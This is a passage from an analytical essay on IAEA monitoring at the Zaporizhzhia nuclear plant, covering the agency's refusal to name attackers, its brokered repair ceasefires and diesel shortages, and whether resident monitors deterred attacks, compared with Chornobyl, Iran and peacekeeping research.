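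Russia and Ukraine were less cautious than the IAEA. The plant's management and Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, blamed the Ukrainian military but gave no evidence, and Ukraine's military rejected this as "nuclear blackmail", according to Newswav's *IAEA*. Both sides then added their own conclusions to the monitors' work. The Ukrainian outlet UNN called the drone Russian in its headline, *IAEA demands access to ZNPP turbine hall following Russian drone damage*. The Russian delegation's *Attack on Nuclear Safety* (2026), circulated in June at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has a caption about IAEA experts inspecting damage "caused by a Ukrainian drone".

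The IAEA had said neither thing. Because it did not name an attacker, each government supplied its own answer and relied on the inspectors' credibility for the rest of its account. An agency that refuses to name an attacker still gets drawn into the argument, and can only ensure that its own statements remain accurate.

### How others named the attacker in 2022

Others have said who shelled the plant. On 7 September 2022, the day after the IAEA published its first findings, the Centre for Information Resilience, a British nonprofit that does open-source investigations, released a study of the summer's attacks. Its researchers examined the available footage and evidence such as the direction of the impact craters, and concluded that the evidence pointed to fire from Russian-controlled areas. People had also seen Russian rocket launchers in those areas, which was consistent with that conclusion.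 Video from the first days of September, when Grossi's team had just arrived, showed Russian launchers firing from around the plant.

A shell that lands at an angle leaves an uneven crater, which an analyst can use to estimate the direction it came from. A line drawn back in that direction on a map crosses territory held by one army or the other. At Zaporizhzhia, the wide reservoir lay between the plant and much of the Ukrainian-held land, so even a rough direction could help show which side fired.

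The IAEA stayed silent in 2022 even though evidence was available, and its own experts saw the same damage as the researchers. This was partly because the IAEA and the researchers had different standards. The researchers could say what the evidence indicated and lose some reputation if they were wrong, but Grossi wanted evidence that nobody could dispute. He also had colleagues living at the plant.

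Their conclusion also had limits. The footage online showed only what people had chosen to film and post. A crater can show which direction a shell came from, but identifying who fired it depends on knowing exactly where the front ran that day. The method also works much better for shells than for the drones that came later, because a shell follows a predictable path, while a pilot can fly a drone around a building and hit it from behind. An analyst who treated the hole in Unit 6 like a crater might confidently reach the conclusion the pilot intended.

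Identifying who launched the drone strikes more reliably would have required other evidence, such as radar tracks, recovered electronics with serial numbers, or intercepted signals between drone and pilot. The two armies are the most likely to have this evidence. Each has an interest in releasing only what helps its case, and if the IAEA relied on one army's radar data, it would be passing on that army's accusation.

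### Grossi's reasons

By 2026, strikes were also hitting the plant's staff and emergency services, and reporters were asking Grossi every few weeks why the IAEA did not name an attacker. He gave different but overlapping reasons.

In July a Russian state news agency asked him when he would be ready to condemn whichever side had broken a ceasefire near the plant. According to РИА Новости, he said he knew that people "in Moscow, and not only in Moscow" expected the IAEA to publicly declare one country guilty and the other innocent, and that he met similar expectations over Iran. He said the IAEA could not do this because it could not independently verify all the circumstances, so he tried to be as clear as possible that such attacks were unacceptable.

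In October he called impartiality fundamentally important for an international organization. He said Western states sometimes made the same demand as Moscow, accepted that his position might annoy both sides, and said the agency would concentrate on its technical mission, РИА Новости reported.

At a press conference in Vienna on 18 November, he returned to the subject of verification. He said the IAEA was an international body of auditors and inspectors and had to be able to check independently whatever it said. It would not name a culprit based only on the parties' own statements, according to РИА Новости. Some Russian coverage summarized this as a lack of authority. He did say that his staff were not political analysts, but the quoted remarks were mostly about what they could prove.

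On its own, impartiality is the weakest of these reasons, because an impartial body can still say who did something if it knows. The IAEA does so in its safeguards work, where it has a legal right to inspect and names countries in its reports. It has also reported Russian trucks in the turbine halls at Zaporizhzhia, and no one could reasonably call that biased.

The argument that the IAEA's mandate doesn't extend to naming attackers is better, but not decisive. In five resolutions listed by the IAEA in September 2025, the Board asked Grossi to monitor nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine and to report regularly, but not to investigate attacks. Still, in March 2024 the Board also wanted his experts to be able to confirm that the five principles were being observed, and most of the principles are rules about what people may do. That task could naturally be read to include saying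 who had broken a principle, if the agency could find out. Grossi himself promised to report violations, but he has reported only what happened, not who was responsible.

Grossi's case on verification is strong for the drone strikes, because the monitors never had evidence of where the weapons were launched. This was partly a choice, since his team had no military experts, although Ukraine had asked for them. Munitions specialists might have said more about the debris at Unit 6. But it would have been much harder to get the Russian army to let them in, and they would still have needed to investigate on both sides of the front.

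Grossi evidently applies his rule against naming an attacker everywhere in Ukraine, not only where Russian soldiers control access. On 7 June 2026 a drone hit the central store for spent fuel near Chornobyl, on Ukrainian-controlled territory that the IAEA could reach without Russia's permission. It badly damaged the building that receives the fuel, including the IAEA's own safeguards office. Asked about blame the next day, Grossi said that both sides accused each other and that the IAEA was "not a political commentator". He said it would publish as much information as it could "so people can draw their own conclusions", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits Chernobyl used fuel facility* (2026).

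### Complaints from Moscow and Kyiv

Russia has complained more persistently than Ukraine. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy in Vienna, began pressing the agency to name the guilty party in June 2023. In August 2026 Likhachev complained that Grossi had commented on an attack without saying who was guilty, and in September the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Grossi was refusing to admit Kyiv's guilt. In November Ulyanov told Kommersant that Grossi had begun to state more clearly that shelling the plant was unacceptable, but still would not call Ukraine responsible.

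Self-interest explains some of this, but Russia has a real grievance about the results of the monitoring. Mines between the fences or trucks beside a turbine are clearly Russian, because only Russia's army is there, but when monitors find a hole in a wall, the agency names no one. Nearly all the violations it can attribute are therefore Russian, even though it applies the same standard of proof to both sides. If Ukraine did send some of the drones, it has avoided an official finding for the same reason.

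The same arrangement also protects Russia. Its soldiers decide which halls and roofs the monitors see and when, as the four weeks in July 2023 showed, so the agency's list of Russian violations includes only what Russia let the monitors see. If Russia staged any of the strikes, as Ukraine says, the agency has not blamed it for them either.

Kyiv complains that when the agency calls on "all sides" to show restraint, it speaks as if Russia and Ukraine were equally responsible for endangering a plant that Russia seized. After the attack on the IAEA's car, Zelenskyy wanted the agency to direct its response at Russia, but it addressed the attack without naming an attacker. The agency's governing bodies have repeatedly voted to blame Russia for the occupation, a judgment Grossi leaves to them while he reports on safety.

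People who defend his silence reply to both governments that the mission could lose its access if he named a culprit. He did not give this reason himself in July, October or November, and doing so would have been unwise because it would have raised the question of what else he was leaving out. If he blamed Russia for a strike, Russia could refuse the next team entry without giving a reason, and if he blamed Ukraine, Kyiv could stop cooperating on repairs to the power lines on its side of the front.

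Critics such as the opinion writer in The Moscow Times see that dependence as the problem. Both views can be right. The monitors give the IAEA facts about pumps, mines and diesel that no satellite could supply, but their presence also gives the Russian army leverage, because it can end their access. It's hard to know how much this influences Grossi, since he lacked proof of who was responsible for most of the strikes anyway. The two reasons for not naming an attacker could be separated only if the agency could prove who carried out an attack and naming them would put the mission at risk, and no such case has come up.

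## Attacks and local ceasefires in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 the fighting kept cutting the plant's power lines, and repair crews could not reach the damage while both armies were shooting. Grossi began to negotiate short truces so that the crews could work. The IAEA could do this without knowing who had fired at what. Grossi's refusal to name attackers annoyed both governments, but it probably made him more acceptable to them as a broker.

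### A month on diesel

On 23 September 2025 the plant lost its main connection to the Ukrainian grid, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line. The 330-kilovolt backup, Ferosplavna-1, had been out since May, so diesel generators had to power the cooling pumps for a month. This was the plant's tenth loss of off-site power since the invasion and by far the longest.

Russia said Ukrainian shelling had damaged the line and was keeping crews away. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had cut it on purpose to connect the plant to the Russian grid. Grossi got both governments to accept a ceasefire around the damage without trying to settle who had caused it. Repairs started on 18 October, and the plant had outside power again on 23 October.

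The local ceasefire was a small version of the protection zone that Grossi had failed to get in 2022 and 2023, in that both armies agreed not to fire in a particular place. They could presumably accept it this time because it would end within days and neither had to give up a position or concede anything about who owned the plant.

### How a local ceasefire works

The IAEA negotiates with each government about a particular piece of damaged equipment and announces a ceasefire once both have agreed. Each army promises only to hold its fire around the repair site for a limited time. The sixth ceasefire began on 5 June 2026 and was to last until 23 June, according to *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Begins Repairs After IAEA-Brokered Ceasefire* (2026). The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026) reports that Rosatom's head, Alexey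 Likhachev, expected the seventh to last about a week.

Deminers go in first, and technicians follow. Which side sends the technicians depends partly on where the damage is. In January 2026, the Ukrainian grid operator's staff repaired the backup line, and an IAEA team traveled from Vienna to the front to watch, according to the IAEA's *Update 337*. In June, both sides sent technicians because the damaged pylons stood along the Dnieper, which is the front line there, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA secures ceasefire for repairs to power line supplying ZNPP*.

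The monitors who live at the plant observe repairs on the Russian-held side. The IAEA's *Update 343* describes their work during the fifth ceasefire, at the switchyard of the coal-fired power station next door. After two days of demining, they entered the switchyard and saw damaged breakers, disconnectors, transformers and cables. They then watched the repairs every day until the backup line was reconnected on 5 March. The technicians took some of the parts from elsewhere in the switchyard, and they restored only one of the two routes by which the line normally reaches the plant.

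A ceasefire ends when the repairs are done or the agreed time runs out, after which either army can hit the same line again. Grossi had brokered nine ceasefires by 5 December 2026. The first four allowed five separate repairs, according to the IAEA's *Update 342* (2026).

| Ceasefire | Began | What needed repair | Wait for the ceasefire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 October 2025 | Dniprovska, out since 23 September | 25 days | Power back on 23 October |
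| 2 and 3 | Late 2025, at least one in December | In December, a backup link through the coal-fired station's switchyard | Not known | Link repaired |
| 4 | Mid-January 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, out since 2 January | About two weeks | Line worked until 10 February |
| 5 | 27 February 2026 | Switchyard equipment for Ferosplavna-1, out since 10 February | 17 days | Line back on 5 March |
| 6 | 5 June 2026 | Dniprovska, out since 24 March | 73 days | Line repaired but still out of use in November |
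| 7 | 5 September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, out since 20 August | 16 days | Power back by 7 September |
| 8 | 15 October 2026 | 330-kilovolt equipment near the coal-fired station, hit in September | 18 days after the last strike | Repaired by 23 October |
| 9 | 5 December 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, out since 25 November | 10 days | Repairs reported that day |

The plant soon needed the backup line repaired during the fifth ceasefire. On 6 March, the day after the line returned to service, it was the plant's only source of off-site power for several hours while the main line was off for maintenance, according to the IAEA's *Update 344* (2026). On 24 March the main line failed. If the backup had still been broken, the plant would have had to rely on diesel generators.

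The sixth ceasefire went much less well. Grossi needed more than ten weeks to arrange it, partly because the line was damaged where it crosses the river, according to the IAEA's *Update 346* (2026). On 11 June, with the ceasefire in force and crews still preparing, an attack on a substation across the Dnieper cut Ferosplavna-1, the only line still working. Arab News' *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses all external power despite ceasefire for repairs* (2026) reported that this was the plant's 19th loss of off-site power. The ceasefire was meant to protect work on the broken line, but it evidently did not protect the substation supplying the plant in the meantime.

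The Dniprovska line still supplied no power after crews repaired it. Grossi told the IAEA's Board in September that damage at a substation was keeping it out of use. Likhachev said the line had been ready since 23 July and blamed "inaction" by the Ukrainian authorities, who had not publicly responded when The Straits Times published his remarks. Both accounts may be true, since the Ukrainians might have been slow to repair the substation. But Likhachev didn't mention the damage, which would explain the delay even if Kyiv was acting in good faith.

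Meanwhile, the outages were becoming more frequent. The plant lost all off-site power 12 times in the four years to early March 2026, and another 16 times by 25 November. It had ten power lines before the war but only one for much of 2026, so a single hit on that line, or on a substation feeding it, was enough to cut all off-site power.

### The diesel shortage

Each blackout also used up diesel that was hard to replace. The plant told the monitors that a delivery planned for May had been postponed because of military activity. When Ferosplavna-1 failed on 20 August, the generators ran for 18 days. World Nuclear News reported that in late August the monitors watched trucks bring in "several dozens of tonnes" of diesel from two stores near the plant. A plant spokeswoman said shelling of the access roads prevented further deliveries.

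To save fuel, operators cut the number of running generators from four to two and began running the cooling pumps only part of the time. The monitors asked for records of when each pump had run and for the temperatures in the reactors and fuel pools. NEI Magazine reported that on 1 September they saw staff bring a mobile generator and a mobile pump to the site in case things got worse. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that the plant had also raised the water level in its six spent fuel pools, which gives operators more time if cooling stops.

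Grossi told the Board that the plant had "little more than a week" of diesel left by the time the seventh ceasefire let Ukrainian technicians reach the line, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026) reports that he thanked both sides once the power was back.

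Drones struck the coal-fired station on 19, 20 and 27 September and damaged transformers that help supply the nuclear plant, the Ukrainian site h.ua reported. The eighth ceasefire was for repairing this damage, about two kilometers from the reactors. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported on 23 October that crews had finished the work under IAEA supervision. The repair made the connection to Ferosplavna-1 more reliable but could not improve the rest of the line.

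### The 28th loss of power

At 5:28 a.m. on 25 November 2026, the plant again lost the Ferosplavna-1 power line, which the IAEA said was reportedly due to military activity. Four diesel generators started automatically. Operators later stopped two of them and turned off the site's heating.

Operators also shut down every pump that removes heat from the reactors. World Nuclear News reported that the only cooling pumps left running were those for the spent fuel pools at Units 1 and 6. The reactors had been shut down for years, which reduced the risk. The coolant was still within its normal temperature range but was warming up, so operators would have to restart pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days.

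On 1 December the plant told the agency it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly the first delivery since March. The August fuel had come from stores nearby, so the plant presumably did not count it as a delivery. A hundred tonnes is less than a twentieth of what the site reportedly held in September 2022. The delivery seems to have helped, since on 5 December the plant still reported more than ten days' supply.

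Grossi wanted both sides to agree to regular diesel deliveries under IAEA monitoring. IAEA experts would escort the convoys, watch the fuel go into the plant's tanks and check periodically how the plant used it. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026) quotes the agency's description of the plan. The checks on use matter because military trucks and tanks also burn diesel. Ukraine has reason to block fuel convoys to a Russian garrison, and inspectors who could account for the fuel would make the deliveries easier to accept. Escorting a convoy would be riskier for the monitors than counting pumps. The IAEA was still negotiating the arrangement in December.

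The ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December. It covered repair work on the north bank of the Dnieper, and the agency sent a team to observe. It is unclear whether the repair was finished by that evening. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) says in its headline that it was, but its text says that the ceasefire allowed work to start and that the plant was still relying on its generators. Hyatt reported the ceasefire without mentioning any finished repair. Xinhua's headline may well have been premature.

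Even if the repair were finished, the plant would have only one power line, so the IAEA said after the November failure that both sides also needed to agree on repairs to the Dniprovska line and its substation.

### Attacks on the people who run the plant

While the two governments were cooperating on repairs, drones were hitting the plant's staff and the services they depended on. After the attack on the Unit 6 turbine building on 30 May, the attacks continued into the summer.

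On 30 June drones struck the fire station in Enerhodar, which backs up the plant's own brigade in a large emergency. The monitors went there the next day and saw a damaged building and several damaged fire engines. The station had lost much of its capacity, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026). The plant reported further attacks on Enerhodar in mid-July. The casualties on 12 July included some of its workers, and on 13 July drones hit apartment buildings, shops, the hospital and, again, the fire station. The monitors saw smoke from the direction of the hospital. On 14 July a drone attacked a vehicle carrying plant staff but hurt nobody.

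On 15 July Russia told the IAEA that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer. Rosatom named him as Alexander Yakovlev and said the drone hit his vehicle at the edge of the industrial site, also killing his driver. Grossi condemned "the reported incident" as an attack on the plant and its management. He chose the word "reported" because the agency had the news from Moscow. World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) gave Rosatom's account and the IAEA's response but included no comment from Kyiv.

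On the morning of 18 August a drone exploded at a bus stop where staff wait for transport to the plant. hromadske's *Drone explodes at bus stop used by Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* reported that the plant's director first told the monitors that one person had died and 15 were injured. The plant later raised the total to 20 casualties, including the one death. The Russian magazine Профиль reported that the director called it the worst thing that had happened to the plant. A week later another drone injured two workers near the cooling pond. Strikes on 30 October and 9 November each killed plant workers.

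Grossi told the Board in September that endangering staff was a "clear violation" of the seven pillars. He could also have cited the first of his five principles. Moscow blamed Ukraine for these attacks, as it had for the strike on Unit 6, which Kyiv had denied carrying out.

Every ceasefire was announced for equipment repairs. None was meant to protect engineers on their way to work, and cooperation on power lines did not lead to wider restraint. The fire station was hit a week after the sixth ceasefire was due to end, and the October killing came a week after crews finished the repair under the eighth.

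### The visit that Grossi postponed

Grossi had planned to visit the plant and Enerhodar on 20 and 21 August, at the same time as a routine rotation of the monitors, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. On the day of the bus stop explosion, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova condemned "Ukraine's decision to disrupt the trip", according to NAMPA's *Ukraine Disrupts Grossi's Planned Trip to ZNPP, Energodar on August 20–21* (2026). Likhachev said Grossi had made clear that Kyiv alone was to blame, РИА Новости reported. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated the charge in the Security Council on 24 August.

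The visit did not take place. The plant's Russian-appointed director, Yuri Chernichuk, told Vesti on 20 August that the IAEA had postponed the trip without setting a new date, citing the safety of the team due to travel. His account is second-hand and he works for one side, but it is believable because a drone had just killed someone on the staff's route to work, and the plant lost its last power line on the day Grossi was due to arrive.

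The IAEA appears to have postponed the trip because it was too dangerous, but Russia has not shown that Ukraine was responsible for the danger. Zakharova's phrase could refer to the bus stop attack or to Ukraine refusing to guarantee safe passage, which are very different accusations. The first depends on Ukraine having flown the drone, which the IAEA did not say. Likhachev was passing on what he said Grossi thought, and Grossi does not publicly blame either country.

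The next team started work on 18 September, so the monitors it replaced seem to have stayed about four weeks longer than planned because of the delay.

### Who would run the plant after a peace deal

The plant has been part of the peace talks since early 2025. In March of that year Grossi welcomed its inclusion in "ongoing conversations" and offered the IAEA's technical support, according to the IAEA's *Update 281* (2025). An American draft in November 2025 would have restarted the plant under IAEA supervision and split its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. In December Zelenskyy said Washington was proposing joint ownership by the United States, Ukraine and Russia, with an American managing it. He wanted a company shared only by the United States and Ukraine. Russia regards the plant as its own. In September 2026 Rostampour reported that the American and Russian proposals still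 differed and that Ukraine opposed both.

"Supervision" of a restart could mean deciding whether a reactor is fit to run, which would require powers the IAEA does not have today. If it meant only more walkdowns, the operator's regulator would still have to make that decision, and Russia and Ukraine would first have to agree on which country's regulator that was.

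## Whether the monitors deterred attacks

On the mission's first anniversary, in September 2023, Grossi said there was "no doubt that this presence was a game changer". The IAEA (2023) credited its monitors with reducing the likelihood of a nuclear accident. In the same statement, it reported that the plant had refused them access to four reactor roofs, that military trucks were in the turbine hall of Unit 1, and that the last 750-kilovolt line had failed twice on one day in August.

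Grossi's claim about accidents is broader than a claim about deterrence, because monitors can make an accident less likely without preventing any attacks, for instance by noticing that diesel is running low. They deter an attack only if they lead someone who would otherwise have attacked to decide against it. Such decisions rarely leave a public trace, so any test of deterrence has to be indirect, starting with how the monitors might have affected an army's choices and what pattern of attacks would follow.

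### How a few engineers might stop an attack

Grossi's theory was that prompt public reports would deter violations. If he was right, attacks should have declined most inside the fence, where the monitors could see them. An attacker who still wanted to do damage would choose targets elsewhere, or weapons that are hard to trace. The threat of public exposure should also have deterred Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukraine needs weapons and money from governments that would be appalled to learn it had shelled a reactor.

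An army might also hold back because it doesn't want to kill international staff. If so, we would expect it to have avoided the buildings where the monitors lived and worked, and the convoys that brought them in. This motive would have given it no reason to spare a substation across the river.

The monitors may also have helped by giving both governments a reason to keep dealing with the IAEA, which could then arrange local pauses in the fighting that neither would offer the other directly. These pauses would depend on both sides wanting them, and the shooting could resume afterwards, so they would not necessarily reduce attacks overall.

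### Blackouts before and after the principles

The plant's complete losses of off-site power are the easiest events to count. It had seven in about 15 months of war before Grossi presented the five principles, according to the United Nations. World Nuclear News counted the November blackout as the 28th, so the plant had another 21 between Grossi's presentation and 5 December 2026, a period of a little over 42 months.

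| Period | Months | Losses of all off-site power | Losses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion to the five principles (24 February 2022 to 30 May 2023) | 15.2 | 7 | 0.46 |
| After the principles (to 5 December 2026) | 42.2 | 21 | 0.50 |
| – of which to early March 2026 | 33.2 | 5 | 0.15 |
| – of which since early March 2026 | 9.0 | 16 | 1.8 |

The blackout rate was nearly the same before and after the principles. The increase is too small to be meaningful, because one more blackout in the first period would have raised that period's rate to 0.53 and turned the increase into a decrease. These totals show no clear effect of the principles on the plant's power supply.

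The averages don't show how much the blackout rate changed after Grossi's speech, though. In the first 33 months, the plant lost power at only a third of the earlier rate, with just two blackouts before the month-long one that began in September 2025. In 2026 the rate rose to about twelve times what it had been since the speech, even though the same principles were in force and monitors were still at the plant. The figures available in the summer of 2025 could have supported an argument that the principles were working, but if they were, something else has to explain why they stopped.

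The comparison has a more basic flaw as a test of the monitors. They arrived in September 2022, so they were already at the plant for nine of the 15 months before the principles and for most of the first seven blackouts. The table therefore provides some evidence about the effect of the principles and Grossi's promise to report violations, but very little about the effect of having people on the site.

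Blackouts are also a poor measure of attacks. An army could cut several of the plant's pre-war lines without causing a blackout, but for much of 2026 one hit was enough. Suppose that each line is out of service a tenth of the time and that lines fail independently. A plant with two lines would then be without outside power 1 percent of the time, and a plant with one line 10 percent, even if attacks were no more frequent. Real lines don't fail independently, since one bombardment can damage two of them, but the surge in blackouts in 2026 must be partly due to earlier damage that nobody had repaired.

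Not every blackout resulted from an attack near the plant. On 23 November 2022, Russian missiles aimed at the national grid cut off all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants at once. The planners of that bombardment were trying to shut down the country's electricity, and four IAEA experts in Enerhodar were unlikely to deter them. The war also changed between the two periods, with more drones and heavier attacks on the grid. A fair test would need a list of every strike on the lines and substations that served the plant, including strikes that caused no blackout, and no such list is public.

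### Sixteen months without a direct hit

The record of direct strikes on the plant better supports the idea that the monitors deterred attacks. Shells hit the site repeatedly in August 2022, before the monitors arrived. After 20 November 2022, there were no direct strikes until drones hit the plant on 7 April 2024, more than 16 months later. After that month's attacks, almost 26 months passed before a drone made a hole in the Unit 6 turbine building. However, drones hit the nearby training center in between, and the cause of the cooling tower fire is still unknown.

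So few hits on a front-line site over such a long time is roughly what one would expect if armies were reluctant to strike where the IAEA was watching, but the timing of the attacks doesn't fit that explanation very well. On 19 and 20 November 2022, when the monitors had been at the plant for eleven weeks, more than a dozen explosions shook it. The monitors could see some of the explosions from their windows. Shells damaged several buildings and pieces of equipment, though nothing essential to safety. Grossi said that whoever was responsible was playing with fire.

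So the monitors' arrival did not stop the shelling. It stopped soon afterwards, but that was six months before the five principles existed, so they can't have been the cause either, though they may have helped to prolong the lull. The exposure theory could still be right if the November attack and the outcry over it taught an army that shelling the plant now had consequences. But the fighting along the Dnieper was changing too. Russia had just withdrawn from the city of Kherson and the river's western bank, and the front near the plant settled down for the winter. The reactors had stopped producing power in September, which gave both sides one less reason to fight over the switchyard. One plant and one lull are not enough to separate these possible causes.

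### What the attackers did instead

A deterrent that works in one place may push attacks to another. By 2026, many of the most harmful strikes were outside the plant's fence, on power lines, substations, the coal-fired station and Enerhodar, the town where the staff live. The monitors could often confirm damage in Enerhodar, but they could not watch the whole grid. This pattern is consistent with an attacker avoiding the IAEA's view, but equally consistent with one who found power equipment and buses easier to hit than a reactor building, or gained more from hitting them.

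The anti-personnel mines between the plant's fences are a clearer test of whether publicity changes conduct, because Russia undoubtedly controlled the ground. The IAEA's public reports did not get Russia to remove the mines or the trucks in the turbine halls, so publicity failed where it had the best chance of working. A general who tolerates a press release about trucks might still be deterred by the prospect of one that blames his army for bombing a reactor. But in years of statements, Grossi has never named an attacker, so neither army has much reason to expect that he will.

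No one has killed an IAEA expert on the mission. The drone attack on one of the agency's cars in December 2024 brought no penalty, and the result would probably have been much the same if someone had died. An army that wanted the monitors gone might even have a reason to hurt one, since Grossi would then have to consider pulling the team out. If an army preferred not to hurt them, it could still attack most of the very large site without going near the building where the four monitors sleep.

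The bargaining theory fits the evidence best. Russia and Ukraine had agreed to nine local ceasefires by 5 December 2026, while each continued to accuse the other of endangering the plant. After the November blackout, the IAEA started talks with both of them within a day, Al-Monitor reported. The agreements are also about as limited as the theory predicts. Each came after an attack had damaged something, and most only allowed crews to repair the damage. On the day the ninth truce took effect, Grossi still expressed "mounting concern" about the plant's power supply and asked both sides for maximum restraint, according to Xinhua.

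It's less clear how much the bargaining depends on monitors who live at the plant. Grossi and his staff conduct the negotiations, and other IAEA teams travel to the front to watch repairs on the Ukrainian side. The resident monitors do supply facts that both governments can accept, such as how many pumps are running and how long the diesel will last, which makes it harder for either government to pretend that a repair can wait. Even so, the two governments did not agree to the first ceasefire until more than three years after the monitors moved in, when the plant had been on diesel for 25 days and the prospect of going without repairs had become frightening.

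### Why no radiation has escaped

The plant has spent more than four years on a front line with monitors present and has not had a radioactive release, which is the strongest-sounding argument for the mission. But Grossi was less sure that the monitors were the reason. In May 2023, three months before he called the mission a game changer, he told the Security Council that "we are fortunate that a nuclear accident has not yet happened", compared the situation to rolling dice, and warned that one day the luck would run out.

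Much of the plant's safety comes from its fuel having cooled for years, so that a blackout now leaves weeks for repairs. Ukraine's regulator, not the monitors, ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, and the IAEA reported that in September 2023 the plant's Russian-appointed management was still keeping Unit 6 hot to make steam for the site.

The plant's operators also did a great deal to keep it safe. Within two months of the Kakhovka reservoir draining, they had started drilling wells beside the ponds that cool the reactors' water. Four wells were working by the end of August 2023, and they planned ten to twelve. They also kept the generators running and rationed fuel when necessary, at one point with about a third of the pre-war maintenance staff. The monitors watched and reported on this work, and may have improved some of it by asking awkward questions.

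Both armies also have selfish reasons to avoid hitting a reactor or a fuel pool, even if they care nothing for the IAEA or the law of war. A serious radioactive release would contaminate Russian troops and land that Russia claims, as well as Ukrainian towns and fields, and each government hopes to end the war with a working power plant. Cutting a power line, however, hurts the enemy while leaving time to restore the line before the fuel overheats. Attacks since 2022 have mostly spared the reactors and repeatedly hit the electricity supply, which is much what we would expect from these incentives even without monitors.

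Since January 2023 the IAEA has had teams at all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants. This was sensible for safety, but it left no similar plant in the same war without monitors, which is the comparison that would show whether they deterred attacks. Zaporizhzhia can be compared only with its own first six months of occupation, when the front was moving and the reactors were still running, or with nuclear sites in other circumstances.

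### The drone that hit the Chornobyl shelter

Chornobyl is the closest of these. At about 1:50 a.m. on 14 February 2025, the IAEA team stationed there heard an explosion. A drone had hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the reactor destroyed in 1986. IAEA experts inspected the arch the next day and found that the drone had torn a hole about six meters across through both its outer and inner cladding. Insulation in the roof was still smouldering two weeks later. Radiation levels outside did not rise, but in December 2025 the IAEA concluded that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Ukraine's finance ministry thought repairs might cost more than €100 million.

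By then the monitors had lived at Chornobyl for two years, and the government in charge of the site wanted them to see everything. The physical evidence was also better than any the monitors had at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine displayed the remains of a drone, and the IAEA's experts found them consistent with a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers. The agency still blamed neither side. Russia denied responsibility and said Ukraine had made the accusation to disrupt peace talks.

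Most outside analysts blamed Russia but were less certain whether it hit the shelter on purpose. McKenzie Intelligence Services, a British consulting firm, thought the strike was almost certainly deliberate because Shaheds fly to coordinates set before launch. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a British colonel, thought nobody could be sure, since Russia had launched more than a hundred drones that night. Ukraine's air force counted 133 and said it had shot down 73.

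If the strike was deliberate, the attacker was willing to hit one of the most famous nuclear sites in the world with IAEA staff close enough to hear it. If the drone had gone astray, the monitors had no decision to influence. Neither possibility supports the claim that monitors deter attacks. Accidental hits also become more likely as more drones fly past a site, whether or not monitors live there. According to World Nuclear News, the IAEA reported 91 drone alerts at Chornobyl in a single update in late November 2026, including drones within 100 meters of the spent fuel store. A drone had already badly damaged that store in June.

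### Inspectors in Iran and Russians at Bushehr

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors worked regularly at the sites but did not live there. They stayed in Iran throughout the fighting but could not visit the sites, and they left on 4 July.

Nobody was stationed in the buildings, so the strikes don't show what would have happened if someone had been. They do show that a facility can be open to international inspectors and still be attacked. The threat of being identified deters only attackers who want to stay hidden, so it could not have deterred Israel and the United States, which proudly announced their attacks.

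The inspectors' work may even have made the attack easier to justify. On 12 June the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had surely planned the operation long before, but Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for it. Russia and Ukraine both say they want the reactors at Zaporizhzhia to survive, but the attackers in Iran wanted to destroy what was inside the buildings. The inspectors' reports on the contents gave them another argument for doing so.

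Israel treated Bushehr, a power plant on the Gulf coast, differently. Russia built the plant's working reactor, and in June 2025 Rosatom was building two more there, with more than 200 Russian specialists on site. Putin said Israel had agreed to ensure the specialists' safety. On 19 June an Israeli military spokesman announced a strike on the plant, but the military soon called the announcement a mistake.

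This looks more like successful protection than anything at Zaporizhzhia. The Russians at Bushehr had a nuclear-armed government behind them, and its president could speak directly to Israel's prime minister. But Israel had its own reasons to leave the plant alone. A hit on a working reactor could contaminate the Gulf, where several countries get their drinking water, and Bushehr mattered much less to Iran's enrichment program than Natanz or Fordow did. It is therefore unclear whether the Russians' presence protected the plant or whether Israel would have spared it anyway.

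The war that began in February 2026 weakened the case further. Iran told the IAEA several times that spring that projectiles had landed at or near Bushehr, and it reported that fragments of one had killed a guard in early April. Rosatom evacuated most of its staff. The evacuation was reasonable, but it shows a problem with relying on foreigners to shield a site. A government worried about its citizens can ask the attacker for restraint or bring them home, and bringing them home becomes more attractive as the danger grows.

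### Peacekeepers and observers

Studies of international missions across many wars allow comparisons that a single power plant can't provide. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace* (Fortna 2004) tracked whether, and how soon, the same parties fought again after 115 civil wars. Peacekeepers deployed after 41 of the wars, and the other 74 serve as a comparison. Peacekeeping cut the risk of another war by more than 55 percent overall. Observer missions, small teams that watch whether the parties keep to an agreement, cut it by about 81 percent, and traditional peacekeeping missions cut it by about 86 percent.

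The figure for observers suggests that even a few outsiders can make a difference, but all the missions Fortna studied arrived after the fighting had ended. By then, each side might prefer peace but fear that the other was preparing an attack, and observers can help by reporting that it isn't. At Zaporizhzhia, Russia and Ukraine were still openly fighting.

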